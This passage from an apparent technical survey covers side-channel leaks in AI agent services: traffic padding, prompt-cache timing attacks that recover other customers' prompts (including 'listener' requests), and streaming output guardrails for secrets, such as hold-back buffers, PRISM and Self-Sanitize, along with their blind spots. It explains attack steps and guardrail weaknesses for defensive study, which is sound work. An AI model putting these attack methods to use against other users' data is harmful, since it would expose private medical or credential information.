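| BuFLO (2012) | Equal packets at a fixed rate for a minimum time | Over 100% | Not given |
| Tamaraw (2014) | A separate fixed rate in each direction, with the total padded up to a whole block | 135% | 78% |
| Walkie-Talkie (2017) | Bursts reshaped so that pairs of sites look alike | About 31% | About 34% |

The Tamaraw figures come from a deployment on the real Tor network. Tamaraw has a provable upper limit on any attacker's accuracy, which few defences of this kind have. WTF-PAD and FRONT, which mix dummy packets into the traffic, add less overhead but have fared worse. Recent attacks based on neural networks can still identify sites with over 90% accuracy despite these defences.

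The same three researchers explain this pattern in a companion paper, *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026). They split the total leak into three parts that add up exactly:

total leak = leak from sizes + extra leak from directions + extra leak from timing

Tor sends everything in cells of 512 bytes, so packet sizes leaked almost nothing in a test with 95 websites. Packet directions still leaked an estimated 0.637 bits. FRONT cut that by 63%, but timing still leaked about 0.021 bits more. Each amount counts only what an eavesdropper could not already work out from the features before it. Similarly, a stream of perfectly padded chunks hides their sizes but exposes their timing if each chunk goes out whenever the model is ready.

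The two papers disagree about Tamaraw. The companion paper lists it among the broken defences because, it says, Tamaraw fixes packet lengths but leaves timing open to attack. This is hard to reconcile with the fixed rates described in the other paper, and with a proven limit on the attacker's accuracy. Tamaraw does reveal the number of blocks, much as a fixed-rate stream reveals which standard length it ran to.

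The table probably overstates the overheads of pacing a text stream. A web page arrives in a few large bursts, so sending it at a steady rate requires either a long wait or a lot of padding. A model writes text at a fairly steady rate of a few hundred bytes a second, which is already close to the regular pace that the defence imposes.

### Buying a measured amount of privacy

NetShaper (2024) takes a middle course between random decoys and a rigid schedule. It sits between the application and the network and shapes the traffic at regular intervals, with random noise in what it sends. In return it offers a mathematical guarantee known as differential privacy. Take two similar streams, A and B, and any pattern of traffic that an eavesdropper might see. Then

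chance of the pattern under A ≤ *e*^ε × chance of the pattern under B + δ

The operator chooses ε and δ, and smaller values mean more privacy. If δ is zero and the two streams are equally likely, an eavesdropper can guess which one is running with an accuracy of at most *e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε). This limit is 52.5% when ε is 0.1 and 73% when ε is 1. NetShaper can calculate the least extra bandwidth and delay needed for a given ε, so the operator can see the overhead before choosing it.

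This guarantee is harder to maintain for agents, for two reasons. First, every interval uses up some privacy. By the simplest accounting rule, the values of ε add up, so 50 intervals at 0.1 each total 5, which allows an eavesdropper to be right up to 99.3% of the time. Tighter accounting gives lower totals, but a long agent run still needs a very small ε per interval and therefore more noise. Second, the guarantee covers only streams that count as similar under the chosen settings. The builder has to check that an ordinary lookup and a fraud check count as similar, because otherwise the guarantee does not cover the one difference that matters.

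### Whether pacing can remove the leak entirely

Liu and colleagues go further in the first of their papers and argue that any efficient system must leak something. They measure leakage as mutual information, the average number of bits that an eavesdropper learns about a secret from the traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues used the same measure when they tried to tell ten models apart by their traffic, which could reveal at most 3.32 bits about which model was in use. They estimated that burst sizes alone revealed 3.02 bits, and that gaps between packets alone revealed 1.68 bits.

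The argument concerns two activities whose traffic differs before it leaves the system. It uses four quantities:

- Δ is the difference between the two activities on some measure, such as total bytes.
- *C* is the most that the system changes the traffic, on average, on its way out. Delay and padding both count as change, so an efficient system keeps *C* small.
- *L* is how strongly the measure reacts to such changes.
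- ρ is the share of the remaining difference that the eavesdropper's equipment can pick up.

Encryption and transmission can shift each activity's measure by at most *L* × *C*. In the worst case for the eavesdropper the two shift towards each other, which leaves a difference of Δ − 2*LC*. If that is above zero, and the two activities are equally likely, then

leakage ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2*LC*) / 2)² bits

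In the researchers' example, ρ is 0.8, Δ is 1 and *LC* is 0.2. The leak is then at least 0.04 bits, and the best possible attacker guesses correctly at least 62% of the time. Small leaks add up over repeated sessions. By the researchers' inequalities, an eavesdropper who watched 100 independent sessions of the same activity would be wrong less than 3% of the time. An agent that runs the same task every morning gives an eavesdropper this kind of repetition.

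However, the formula does not apply to a true fixed-rate stream. Such a stream makes the two activities look identical on the network, removing the whole difference Δ. This requires changing the traffic so much that 2*LC* is at least as large as Δ, a case the theorem explicitly excludes. The theorem shows that a system must leak if it changes its traffic by less than this.

Liu and colleagues consider the exclusion harmless because they think no usable system would accept the overhead, citing BuFLO and Tamaraw as evidence. They conclude that designers should give up on zero leakage and minimise leakage within fixed limits, for example 10% more bandwidth and 50 milliseconds more delay. Their argument is convincing for a network that carries video, calls and web pages together, since making a video and a text message look alike would add an impractical amount of overhead. It is much less convincing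 for one text stream. A schedule of 8 tokens per 100 milliseconds meets the delay limit on average. It exceeds the bandwidth limit, using about 22% more than unpadded batches, but the extra is little more than a kilobyte for a 400-token answer.

In practice, a fixed-rate stream still leaks some information. An eavesdropper can see when it starts, which of the standard lengths it has, and any image or outgoing request sent outside it. Pacing also hides nothing from the client receiving the stream, whose software can tell dummy chunks from real ones and can therefore still measure how long the agent spent on a lookup or how soon the first real token arrived.

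## Hiding whether the first token came from a cache

Fixed-rate release evens out the gaps after the first output token, but a client can still time the wait for that token. On a shared server, this wait can reveal what other customers have sent, because of the prompt cache. Before a model writes, it processes the prompt and computes a large set of numbers for each token, which it uses while writing. A prompt cache stores these numbers for the opening part of a prompt. If a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, the server loads the stored numbers and processes only the rest, so the first output token arrives sooner. The match has to begin at the start of the prompt because each token's numbers depend on all the tokens before it.

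### Why agents depend on prompt caches

An agent's prompt usually begins with tool descriptions, then instructions, which together can run to thousands of tokens. Many agents resend all their working text with each model call, so most of each prompt repeats the previous one.

Turning the cache off would stop the leak, but few operators could accept the extra delay and expense. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can cut the time to first token by up to 80%. If the first token takes 2 seconds without a cache and 0.4 seconds with one, an agent that makes 20 calls in sequence would take about 30 seconds longer without the cache. On most of its current models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to write text to the cache for 30 minutes, and 0.1 times to read it back. Over 20 calls, the opening the prompts share would cost 1.25 + 19 × 0.1 = 3.15 times the ordinary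 price of processing it once, compared with 20 times without the cache.

### How a fast reply reveals another customer's text

Suppose two clinics use the same agent service, and a receptionist at one asks it to "book a follow-up for Mark Ellery, who has diabetes". Someone at the other clinic sends the same sentence with different endings, such as "who has asthma", and times each reply. The first token arrives sooner when the ending matches the cached text. The attacker can then add the correct ending to the prompt and guess the next few words.

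Caches store text in blocks, which are 16 tokens long in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. This makes the attack harder, because the attacker may have to guess a whole block at once. Providers also cache only long prompts, of at least 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's current models, but an agent's instructions are often that long on their own.

The large providers don't share caches between organisations. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* both state this rule. However, an operator that serves all its customers through one provider account counts as a single organisation, so its customers can share a cache. An operator that runs its own model server has to set up any cache separation itself.

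If the operator passes on the provider's count of cached tokens, the attacker can detect cache hits without timing the replies. The cache also holds any tool results the model has read, which is another reason to strip customer records before they reach the model.

### A separate cache for each customer

The most direct defence is to stop customers from reusing each other's cached text. The server mixes a secret value for each customer, called a salt, into the key it uses to look up stored text, so the same prompt from two customers produces different keys. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains where the salt goes in three kinds of cache: at the start of the chain of block keys in vLLM, at the root of the search tree in SGLang, and in front of the prompt in a cache that stores complete answers. Salting does not protect a cache that matches prompts by similar meaning, because that lookup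 doesn't compare exact keys.

Operators who use OpenAI's models can send a different `prompt_cache_key` for each customer, such as `support:customer_123`. OpenAI says this helps prevent customers from probing for each other's text. But OpenAI mostly describes the keys as a way to keep cache accounting separate, so an operator should check reply times as well as reported token counts.

Separate caches preserve most of an agent's savings from caching, because each run mostly reuses its own text. If other customers keep a shared opening in the cache, reading it in 20 calls costs 20 × 0.1 = 2 times the price of processing it once. With a separate cache, it costs 3.15 times that price, which preserves about 94% of the saving. Only the first call is slow, and on recent models the operator can avoid that by asking OpenAI to prepare the cache before the customer's first question. A customer who asks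 only one question gets no benefit from a separate cache.

Separate caches add more delay on a busy server that the operator runs. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested 64 customers whose prompts shared one sensitive opening on a server running Llama-3-8B, a small open model. At 8 requests a second, the median time to first token was 88 milliseconds with separate caches and 86 with a shared one. At 16 requests a second, it was 1,858 milliseconds with separate caches and 542 with a shared one, because the server was near capacity and had to process the same opening separately for each customer.

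The operator can avoid much of this by sharing only the public part of the prompt and starting the salt where customers' text begins to differ. *Governing the KV Cache* includes this option. If every customer's agent has the same tools and instructions, a fast reply on that part reveals only that someone has used the agent recently. Anything that varies between customers, including documents the agent has looked up, has to come after the salt.

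### Delaying answers only when someone is probing

Another approach keeps the shared cache but makes cached answers look slow. Delaying every sensitive request this way is costly: in one of Yan and Zhang's tests, it raised the median time to first token from 149 to 417 milliseconds. Their system, Mirage, applies the delay only when a customer seems to be guessing. It works as follows:

1. **Spot the guesses.** An attacker has to try many continuations of the same opening. For each signed-in user, Mirage keeps a score for every sensitive opening. A new continuation adds 1, an exact repeat adds nothing, and the score decays by 0.5% a second. Delays start when the score passes 1, so the first new continuation gets through at full speed and a second one soon afterwards does not. A score of 2 takes about 138 seconds to fall back to 1. Anonymous users all share one score.
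2. **Hold the first token.** Mirage releases it at max(actual time, target), where the target is a typical time for a slow, uncached answer. If the token is ready after 150 milliseconds and the target is 418, Mirage holds it for 268.
3. **Shift the rest of the stream.** The model keeps writing during the hold. At one token every 30 milliseconds, about nine tokens would pile up and arrive in a burst, which would give the delay away. Mirage therefore delays every later chunk by the same 268 milliseconds, and the gaps between them stay natural.
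4. **Set the target.** Mirage fits a straight line to the times of recent uncached requests, since longer prompts take longer. It adds the 97th percentile of the amounts by which those requests overran the line, then a 20% margin and up to 10 milliseconds of random delay. It applies the target to cached and uncached requests alike, so only the slowest 3% or so of uncached answers should come out later than the rest.
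5. **Shuffle simultaneous answers.** Some servers process the request with the longest cached match first, so the order of the replies can also reveal the right guess. Mirage holds replies to simultaneous guesses briefly and releases them in random order.

Yan and Zhang also tried drawing delays from the full range of uncached times instead of using a high target, which cut the average delay from 35 milliseconds to 10. A classifier could then separate cached from uncached requests with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.53 under the high target. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random cached request above a random uncached one, so guessing scores 0.5. The shorter delays failed because the attacker's wrong guesses were slower than a typical uncached request.

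### How well Mirage worked

Yan and Zhang reran three published attacks on three open models, with up to 10,000 guesses for each secret. These are the success rates on the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters:

| What the attacker recovered, and from what | No defence | Separate caches | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next word, from time to first token | 92.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| A name and medical condition, from time to first token | 59.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
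| The next word, from the order of replies | 68.8% | 0% | 0% |

The first attack succeeded only 6.2% of the time on the smallest model, which processes prompts so quickly that a cache saves little time. The researchers ran these tests with one request at a time, which favours the attacker. Mirage also remained effective when the server handled 16 requests at once.

They then trained a classifier on traffic from the defended system, using every gap in the stream. Without a defence, its AUC was 0.98 or higher. With Mirage, it was 0.56 on Llama-3-8B and 0.60 on the 14-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, a version that used only the later gaps reached 0.63. Yan and Zhang estimate from the 0.53 result that each delayed guess leaks about 0.06 bits, so an attacker would need about 17 guesses per bit. By the same arithmetic, an AUC of 0.63 gives 0.26 bits, or about four guesses per bit.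 The residual leak may therefore be several times larger than they estimate.

Mirage adds almost no latency to ordinary traffic. On public prompts, the median time to first token was 55.2 milliseconds with Mirage and 54.4 without it. In the test with 64 customers, the median was 91 milliseconds at 8 requests a second and 611 at 16, close to the times for the undefended shared cache. Under heavy load, Mirage also handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches did.

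The design never delays the first guess, and only anonymous users share a score, so an attacker with several signed-in accounts would seem to get one full-speed guess from each. An attacker could also wait for the score to decay between guesses. This succeeded 76.5% of the time in an idealised test where the cache never lost the victim's text. Yan and Zhang consider that unrealistic because a busy server would soon discard the text. Their argument is weaker for services that keep text longer, such as Anthropic, which offers a one-hour lifetime, and OpenAI, which offers a twelve-hour one.

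The scoring rule also works badly for agents. Each call in an agent's run continues the same opening with new text, so by the published formula the second call would trigger the delay. If each delay were 268 milliseconds, a run of 20 calls would take about 5 seconds longer. The operator could exempt the agent's instructions or allow more new continuations before the delays begin, but each extra continuation gives an attacker another guess without a delay. The researchers tested single questions, not agent runs.

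### Why random delays fail

Adding a random delay to every reply has the same weakness as random padding, although it seems simpler than Mirage. An attacker can cancel out the delay with enough measurements, and Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in *Where the Savings Go* that one burst of requests is enough to collect them.

Their attack times requests queued around the guess instead of the reply to the guess. Model servers work in steps, each processing a fixed number of tokens from a queue. When a request's text is in the cache, the server skips processing it, and every request queued behind it finishes earlier by the same amount. On an idle server, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. The attacker therefore sends "listener" requests before and after the guess, each containing fresh text and asking for one token. If the guess matches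 cached text, the second group of listeners comes back sooner relative to the first.

Sun and Xiao measure the attacker's success as an advantage: the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached, minus the chance of giving that answer when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Suppose that:

- *k* is the number of listeners in each group, so there are 2*k* in all;
- *s* is the time that the cache saves for the requests behind the guess;
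- *m* is the average random delay (μ in the paper), which follows an exponential distribution and is independent for each reply.

The attacker compares the earliest reply from each group. The earliest of *k* such delays averages only *m*/*k*, so more listeners mean less noise. The difference between the two earliest delays follows a known distribution, the Laplace distribution, and shifting it by *s* gives

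advantage ≥ 1 − e^(−*ks* / 2*m*)

With *k* = 16, *s* = 100 milliseconds and *m* = 200 milliseconds, the exponent is −1,600/400 = −4, and the advantage is at least 0.98. If the text is equally likely to be cached or not, the attacker guesses correctly about 99% of the time, even though the average delay is twice the saving. The earliest reply in each group waits 12.5 milliseconds on average.

Turning the formula around gives the delay needed to hold this attacker to an advantage of 0.1:

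*m* ≥ *ks* / (2 ln(1/0.9))

For the same example, the average delay would have to be about 7.6 seconds per reply, or 3.8 seconds with eight listeners in each group.

The formula assumes that random variation in the server's own speed is negligible, but it agrees with the experiments. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes adding random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. When Sun and Xiao applied this noise to recordings from an idle server, the listeners still had an advantage of about 0.99 for cached texts of 1,024 tokens or more. The proof does not settle whether a delay that shifts many replies by the same amount would work.

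The attack also worked on a busy server. Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic at up to half of the server's capacity, and one guess identified cached texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. For a 1,024-token text, timing the guess's own first token gave an advantage of at most 0.19 at a quarter and half of capacity. At three-quarters of capacity, the listeners' advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, because the server sometimes discarded the victim's text before the guess arrived.

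The attacker learns less when targets are rare, as an eavesdropper does. Sun and Xiao estimate that a "cached" result is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate text in 100 is cached, but this lower bound falls to 14% if one in 1,000 is. They did not test any commercial service.

### What this means for Mirage

Mirage's protection comes from a minimum release time, so the proof about random delays does not apply to it. Its random delay is only an extra, of at most 10 milliseconds. The listener attack is a more serious problem because it never uses the timing of the guess. Even when Sun and Xiao assumed a perfect defence, which made the reply to a cached guess look exactly like the reply to an uncached one, the listeners had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

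Mirage hides the guess similarly. It leaves the server running at full speed so that other requests benefit from the time the cache saves, and the listeners measure that benefit. An attacker could fill the listeners with unrelated public text, which Mirage does not delay. Mirage is therefore probably vulnerable, but neither paper tests this. Sun and Xiao do not mention Mirage, and Yan and Zhang looked for leaks only in the replies to the guesses. Their prototype also served the requests with the longest cached match first, whereas the listener attack assumes that the server takes requests in order of arrival.

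The two papers also address different attacks. Mirage's tests covered attackers who rebuild a prompt a word or field at a time. On a busy server, the listeners can only tell whether someone recently sent a known text of a few hundred tokens or more. Mirage could therefore prevent the first kind of attack and still fail against the second.

Detecting suspicious reuse has a similar weakness. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes a system that shares the cache by default and isolates only prompt openings that different customers reuse in a suspicious way. Sun and Xiao ran its public code after fixing a bug and found that the marks it leaves on suspicious text also leak information. They could detect this signal with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

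They also prove that the benefit a customer gets from text written by *k* others is at most roughly *k* times the leakage the provider allows, because the customer can observe any speed-up that text causes. If the provider allows no leakage, customers get no benefit. The provider could still save some computing by running the server on a schedule that ignores matches between customers, but it would have to add a small pause to every step that might contain a match. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust each other, set by whichever part of the system knows the boundaries between groups. For an agent service, that is usually the operator, because the model provider sees only one account.

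### Caches of retrieved documents

Many agents look up documents and insert them into the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). The documents often follow private text, which makes different customers' prompts differ from the start, so an ordinary cache can't reuse the documents for another customer. Some newer systems cache each document separately and can reuse it anywhere in a prompt after recomputing a small part where it meets the preceding text.

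Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* that this join leaks the private text. The attacker guesses the word just before a shared document, and a correct guess lets the server skip the recomputation. In a case study with a made-up message about a cancer diagnosis, the first token took about 42 milliseconds after a correct guess and 180 after a wrong one. The attacker recovered five words, working backwards from the document, and the 138-millisecond gap was just as large for each. In larger tests, the median gap was about 104 milliseconds.

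The attack recovered every word in those larger tests, but the researchers always included the right word among the 21 candidates. Trying each candidate three times took 63 requests per word. A real attacker would need far more guesses for free-form messages, and would miss any word not on the list.

One of the two parts of their defence makes the server do the full recomputation at the join whether or not the guess is right. This reduced the gap to between −1 and −12 milliseconds in the case study, and to a median of −9 over 75 guessed words. The correct guess was now slightly slower in nearly every case the researchers list, so an attacker who knew the defence could look for slower replies instead. The researchers treat the remaining gap as no signal and did not test this attack.

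The other part pads the private text to a multiple of the cache's block size to hide the text's length, which the server's timing also reveals. With 16-token blocks, this added 7.5 tokens on average and less than 5 milliseconds. But the length attack was measured on a system with 256-token blocks, where padding would add about 128 tokens on average, or roughly 17 milliseconds at the processing speed the researchers measured.

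Neither part hides which document the server reused, and that can be as private as the question. Sun and Xiao built a standard retrieval system over 48 Wikipedia articles and used listeners to work out which of four passages a victim's question had retrieved first. They were right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, against 25% for guessing, though they assumed the attacker knew when the victim asked. An agent that retrieves medical or legal documents therefore also needs a separate document cache for each customer.

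## Checking the output for secrets while it streams

Removing secrets from tool results before the model writes keeps most of them out of the agent's answer, but some tasks need the raw data. An agent that repairs a broken configuration file has to read the file, including any password in it. An output guardrail, which inspects the text and can redact or stop it, is the last chance to catch that password.

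If a guardrail checks a streamed answer only after the stream ends, it can report a leak but not prevent it, because the user already has the text. Checking the text before releasing it delays what the user sees.

### How long the checks take

An operator can hold the whole answer and check it once. To show text sooner, the operator can hold one sentence at a time, and the model can either pause during each check or carry on writing the next sentence into a buffer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built a guardrail that checks while the model keeps writing, and they give formulas for all three arrangements. Suppose an answer has *N* tokens in *M* sentences, the model writes *r* tokens a second, and each check takes *D* seconds:

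| Arrangement | Time to deliver the whole answer |
|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer and check it once | *N*/*r* + *D* |
| Hold each sentence while the model pauses | *N*/*r* + *M* × *D* |
| Hold each sentence while the model keeps writing | *N*/*r* + (*M* − 1) × Δ + *D* |

Here Δ is the time by which a check overruns the writing of the next sentence:

Δ = max(0, *D* − *N*/(*M* × *r*))

If a check finishes before the next sentence is ready, Δ is zero and the check adds no delay. The last check always adds its full time, because the model has nothing left to write while that check runs.

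In the researchers' tests, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check by their four-billion-parameter model took 36 milliseconds. The sentences average only 10 tokens because the software splits text at commas as well as full stops. The table applies the formulas to a model that writes 50 tokens a second and one that writes 500, and adds the wait for the first text. All times start when the model begins to write.

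| Arrangement | 50 tokens/s: first text | 50 tokens/s: whole answer | 500 tokens/s: first text | 500 tokens/s: whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | under 0.01 s | 0.32 s |
| Whole answer held | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| Sentences held, model pauses | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 0.06 s | 0.90 s |
| Sentences held, model keeps writing | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.06 s | 0.60 s |

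At 50 tokens a second, a 10-token sentence takes 200 milliseconds to write, so a 36-millisecond check finishes well before the next sentence is ready. At 500 tokens a second, a sentence takes only 20 milliseconds, so each check overruns by 16 and the answer takes nearly twice as long as it would without checks. Above about 278 tokens a second, the guardrail model is slower than the model writing the answer and limits the speed of the stream.

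For a fast model, holding the whole answer until it has been checked may be the better choice. At 500 tokens a second, this delivers everything in 0.36 seconds, sooner than parallel checking does, and few readers would mind the wait. Holding the output also suits an agent's intermediate steps at any speed, since the software usually needs the complete output before it can act. Over 20 steps at 50 tokens a second, one final check per step adds 0.7 seconds in total, while pausing to check every sentence adds 11.5 seconds.

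Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying recorded answers, so the results exclude queueing and network delays. A guardrail on another company's server could easily take 300 milliseconds per check. At 50 tokens a second, parallel checking would then add 1.8 seconds to the same answer.

### Sentences as the unit of checking

SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences, averaged over five sets of test conversations. It also flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point, ranging from about 4.5% to 15.2% across the sets. If a typical answer has 16 sentences and the errors are independent, that is about one false alarm every 200 sentences, and a 100-sentence report from an agent would have a 38% chance of being interrupted. These figures are for a strict setting that treats "uncertain" verdicts as unsafe. A looser setting would interrupt fewer harmless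 answers but let more doubtful text through.

One of the eight kinds of harm tested was personal information, which included account passwords, but the researchers did not report separate results for credentials. Their sentence splitter also has no special handling for web addresses or code. A password containing a full stop would reach the guardrail in two pieces, and the first might look harmless and be released before the model has written the second.

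### The hold-back buffer

A filter that looks for a known secret needs less context than a model judging a sentence, and it can release text almost continuously. But it must also catch secrets split across two chunks. *ADR-088* (2026), a design decision record from the software company Netresearch, gives the example of a key that arrives as `sk-abcdef012` followed by `3456789` and more characters. A filter that checks each chunk separately finds no complete key in either and releases both.

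The remedy is a hold-back buffer: the filter always keeps the last few characters until enough text has followed to show that they are not part of a secret. Suppose the filter looks for `sk-` followed by at least 16 letters or digits and replaces any match with `[key]`. The shortest text that can match is 19 characters long, so the filter holds back 18:

| Moment | What the model has written | What the user has received |
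|---|---|---|
| After the first chunk | `Your key is sk-abcdef012` | `Your k` |
| After the second chunk | `Your key is sk-abcdef0123456789ghij` | `Your k` |
| End of the stream | The same | `Your key is [key]` |

In general, if *m* is the shortest length at which a pattern can match, the filter has to hold back *m* − 1 characters so that it can detect a secret before releasing its first character. If it searches for an exact value, such as a 64-character key from a file the agent has just read, *m* is the whole length of the value and the buffer needs 63 characters. The pattern with the largest *m* sets the buffer size for every answer.

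Netresearch's filter holds back 128 bytes of output, far more than its patterns need. At 4.5 bytes per token, that is about 28 tokens, which delays each piece of text by 0.57 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The answer still finishes on time because the filter releases the buffer as soon as the model stops.

The filter has to search the original text again each time a chunk arrives. If it searched its own redacted version, the asterisks in a marker such as `sk-***` would break the pattern, and the rest of the key would pass through. To limit memory use, an earlier version of the design stopped filtering after 50 kilobytes, which exposed any secret beyond that point. An update dated one day after the original decision replaced this with a window that moves along the text. Agents can easily write 50 kilobytes, or roughly 11,000 tokens, so a builder should test a filter with a secret near the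 end of a long output.

This filter recognises keys that begin with `sk-`, login tokens that follow the word "Bearer", and credentials inside web addresses. It would miss an ordinary password such as "tuesday lamp 42" unless it searched for that exact value.

### Watching how the model writes

When a language model copies a key from its prompt, it's nearly certain of each token before it writes it. In ordinary prose, several words could usually come next. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, use this difference to detect credentials as an agent writes them. They measure the model's uncertainty by its entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. If the model gives the correct token a probability of at least *q*, and its vocabulary has *V* tokens, then

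entropy ≤ *h*(*q*) + (1 − *q*) × log(*V* − 1)

where *h*(*q*) = −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a probability of 0.9, the entropy can be at most about 13% of its maximum. (The paper gives 15%, but the formula gives 13%.)

Reliable copying therefore produces low entropy, but so do stock phrases and counting upwards, because models are nearly certain when they write those too. Outputs with a leaked credential had an average entropy of 9.4% of the maximum, compared with 18.3% for clean ones. The standard deviation was 14 percentage points in both groups, so the groups overlap heavily.

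PRISM therefore combines entropy with other signals, such as whether the text looks like a credential and whether the agent has just used a tool. It has 16 signals, though seven received no weight in training. It uses them to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1 for each token. A token that scores below 0.3 passes, one between 0.3 and 0.6 becomes `[MASK]`, and a score of 0.6 or more stops the output.

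Tapwal and colleagues tested PRISM on 2,000 tasks in which four agents worked in sequence on a simulated company's files, which contained 40 secrets. Without a defence, 71.2% of tasks leaked at least one secret. The table compares PRISM with two scanners that search code for credentials (TruffleHog and detect-secrets), with Presidio, and with a small model trained to label secrets in text. The last column shows results from a separate test in which they put a space after every four characters of each key.

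| Defence | Tasks that still leaked | Average filter time per task | Unaltered keys detected | Keys with spaces detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 65.8% | 13.7 ms | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 4.0 ms | 67.6% | 4.1% |
| detect-secrets | 43.3% | 3.3 ms | 98.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained labelling model | 15.0% | 19.9 ms | 85% | 48% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 5.5 ms | 100% | 95.9% |

PRISM's filter took at most 20 milliseconds per task, which is negligible beside the time the agents spend writing. PRISM probably stopped every leak that the test counted, although its reported recall is 0.712. For eight of the nine defences tested, the reported recall equals the fall in the leak rate. The labelling model, for example, cut the leak rate from 71.2% to 15.0%, and its reported recall is 0.562. No defence could score above 0.712 on that measure.

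The test counted only exact copies of a secret in the final output, so it would have missed a password that an agent described in words or wrote backwards. PRISM did well on keys disguised in eight ways, such as hexadecimal, but the researchers appear to have altered text that the model had already written. A model that encodes a key as it writes would produce different probabilities. Tapwal and colleagues leave paraphrases and several layers of encoding to future work, along with attackers who deliberately disturb the entropy signal.

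The results on false alarms are harder to interpret. The paper reports no false alarms on the full benchmark, but about one alarm in seven was false on a separate set of 200 tasks. On the full benchmark, 30.8% of the tasks without a leak scored between 0.65 and 0.75, high enough to stop the output under the published rule. In 18 of the 25 cases analysed, PRISM first intervened in the planning agent, which had not yet seen a secret. Stopping the planner prevents a later leak, but it also prevents the agents from doing the work. The researchers warn that PRISM may also block hashes and security certificates, which look like credentials.

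PRISM needs the probability of each token, which a provider's API may not supply. A version that used only the text leaked in 1.4% of cases on the set of 200 tasks. Both versions also release low-risk tokens immediately, so the first characters of a key could already have been sent when the score crosses the threshold. Adding a hold-back buffer after PRISM would make it safer.

### Reading the model's internal state

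Self-Sanitize does include such a buffer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, attached a small classifier to one of the model's later layers, where it reads the numbers the model computes for each token and estimates whether the answer is invading someone's privacy. The system works in four steps:

1. It holds back the latest 10 tokens.
2. If the classifier's average estimate over the last few tokens exceeds 0.9, it interrupts the model and deletes the held tokens.
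3. It adds an instruction that tells the model why it was interrupted.
4. The model continues from the last word the user has seen, usually with a refusal.

The classifier was right about 97% of the time. Fu and colleagues then measured how much private information malicious prompts extracted, averaged over four open models:

| What the prompt tried to obtain | No defence | Self-Sanitize |
|---|---|---|
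| Private examples in the agent's instructions (overlap with the original, 0 to 100) | 48.3 | 7.9 |
| Personal traits inferred from someone's online comments (correct guesses) | 45.0% | 3.0% |
| Details such as card numbers from an earlier conversation (recovered) | 28.8% | 1.7% |

Inferred traits are a useful test because the answer contains no secret string to match. For example, a model may work out where someone lives from their comments about football, even though the location appears nowhere in its input. A pattern filter could not catch this, but a classifier that reads the model's internal state can.

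Self-Sanitize left the worst leak with LLaMA-2, the oldest of the four models, where it reduced the overlap with the private examples only from 57.2 to 20.0. A defence that screened each request with a second model cut the overlap to 0.1, but it also lowered the average score on legitimate work with such examples from 43.4 to 18.4. Self-Sanitize lowered that score only to 42.0.

Fu and colleagues report 2% more generation overhead and 8% more latency, measured as the wait for the first token. That 8% is hard to reconcile with the buffer. At 50 tokens a second, a ten-token buffer takes 0.2 seconds to fill, which is 8% of the wait only if the first token normally takes 2.5 seconds. Operators should measure this wait from the user's side. Fu and colleagues also note that the wait grows in proportion to buffer length, and that the benefit levels off between 5 and 10 tokens.

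The researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same three kinds of request, and trained it only on the first 50 tokens of each answer. Its accuracy is therefore uncertain on other kinds of request and on secrets that appear late in a long report. The method also needs access to the model's internal layers, so it suits operators who run their own models.

### Buffered and asynchronous modes in commercial services

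Operators who use a provider's guardrail usually choose between two modes. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a default synchronous mode, which buffers text and scans it before release, and an asynchronous mode, which sends text immediately and scans it in the background. If the background scan finds a problem, the service blocks all later text. AWS does not support masking sensitive information in asynchronous mode, so operators who need masking have to use synchronous mode and accept the buffering delay.

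A larger buffer means fewer checks, but the user waits longer for each block of text. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters, so an answer of 1,800 characters needs 36 checks. If each took 100 milliseconds and the model paused for it, the checks would add 3.6 seconds. Checking every 500 characters would need four checks and add 0.4 seconds, but at 50 tokens a second the user would wait more than 2 seconds for each block. An interval of 50 characters can also split a key, so a builder should place a test key at every position relative to the boundary and confirm that the guardrail catches it each time.

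Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar choice for OpenAI models on Azure. The default mode checks each block of text before sending it. The Asynchronous Filter mode adds no delay but may flag text late, and Microsoft guarantees the warning only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At 50 tokens a second, that is more than 4 seconds of streaming, long enough to show a whole customer record. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the text streams normally until a message marks a passage of nearly 1,000 characters as protected material.

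Microsoft advises developers who use this mode to have their applications remove text that turns out to break the rules. This helps when the risk is someone reading the screen, but not when the client saves each chunk on arrival, because the server can't take a secret back. Netresearch reached the same conclusion about its own filter, which can redact text as it streams but can enforce a rule that forbids the whole answer only when the server doesn't stream.

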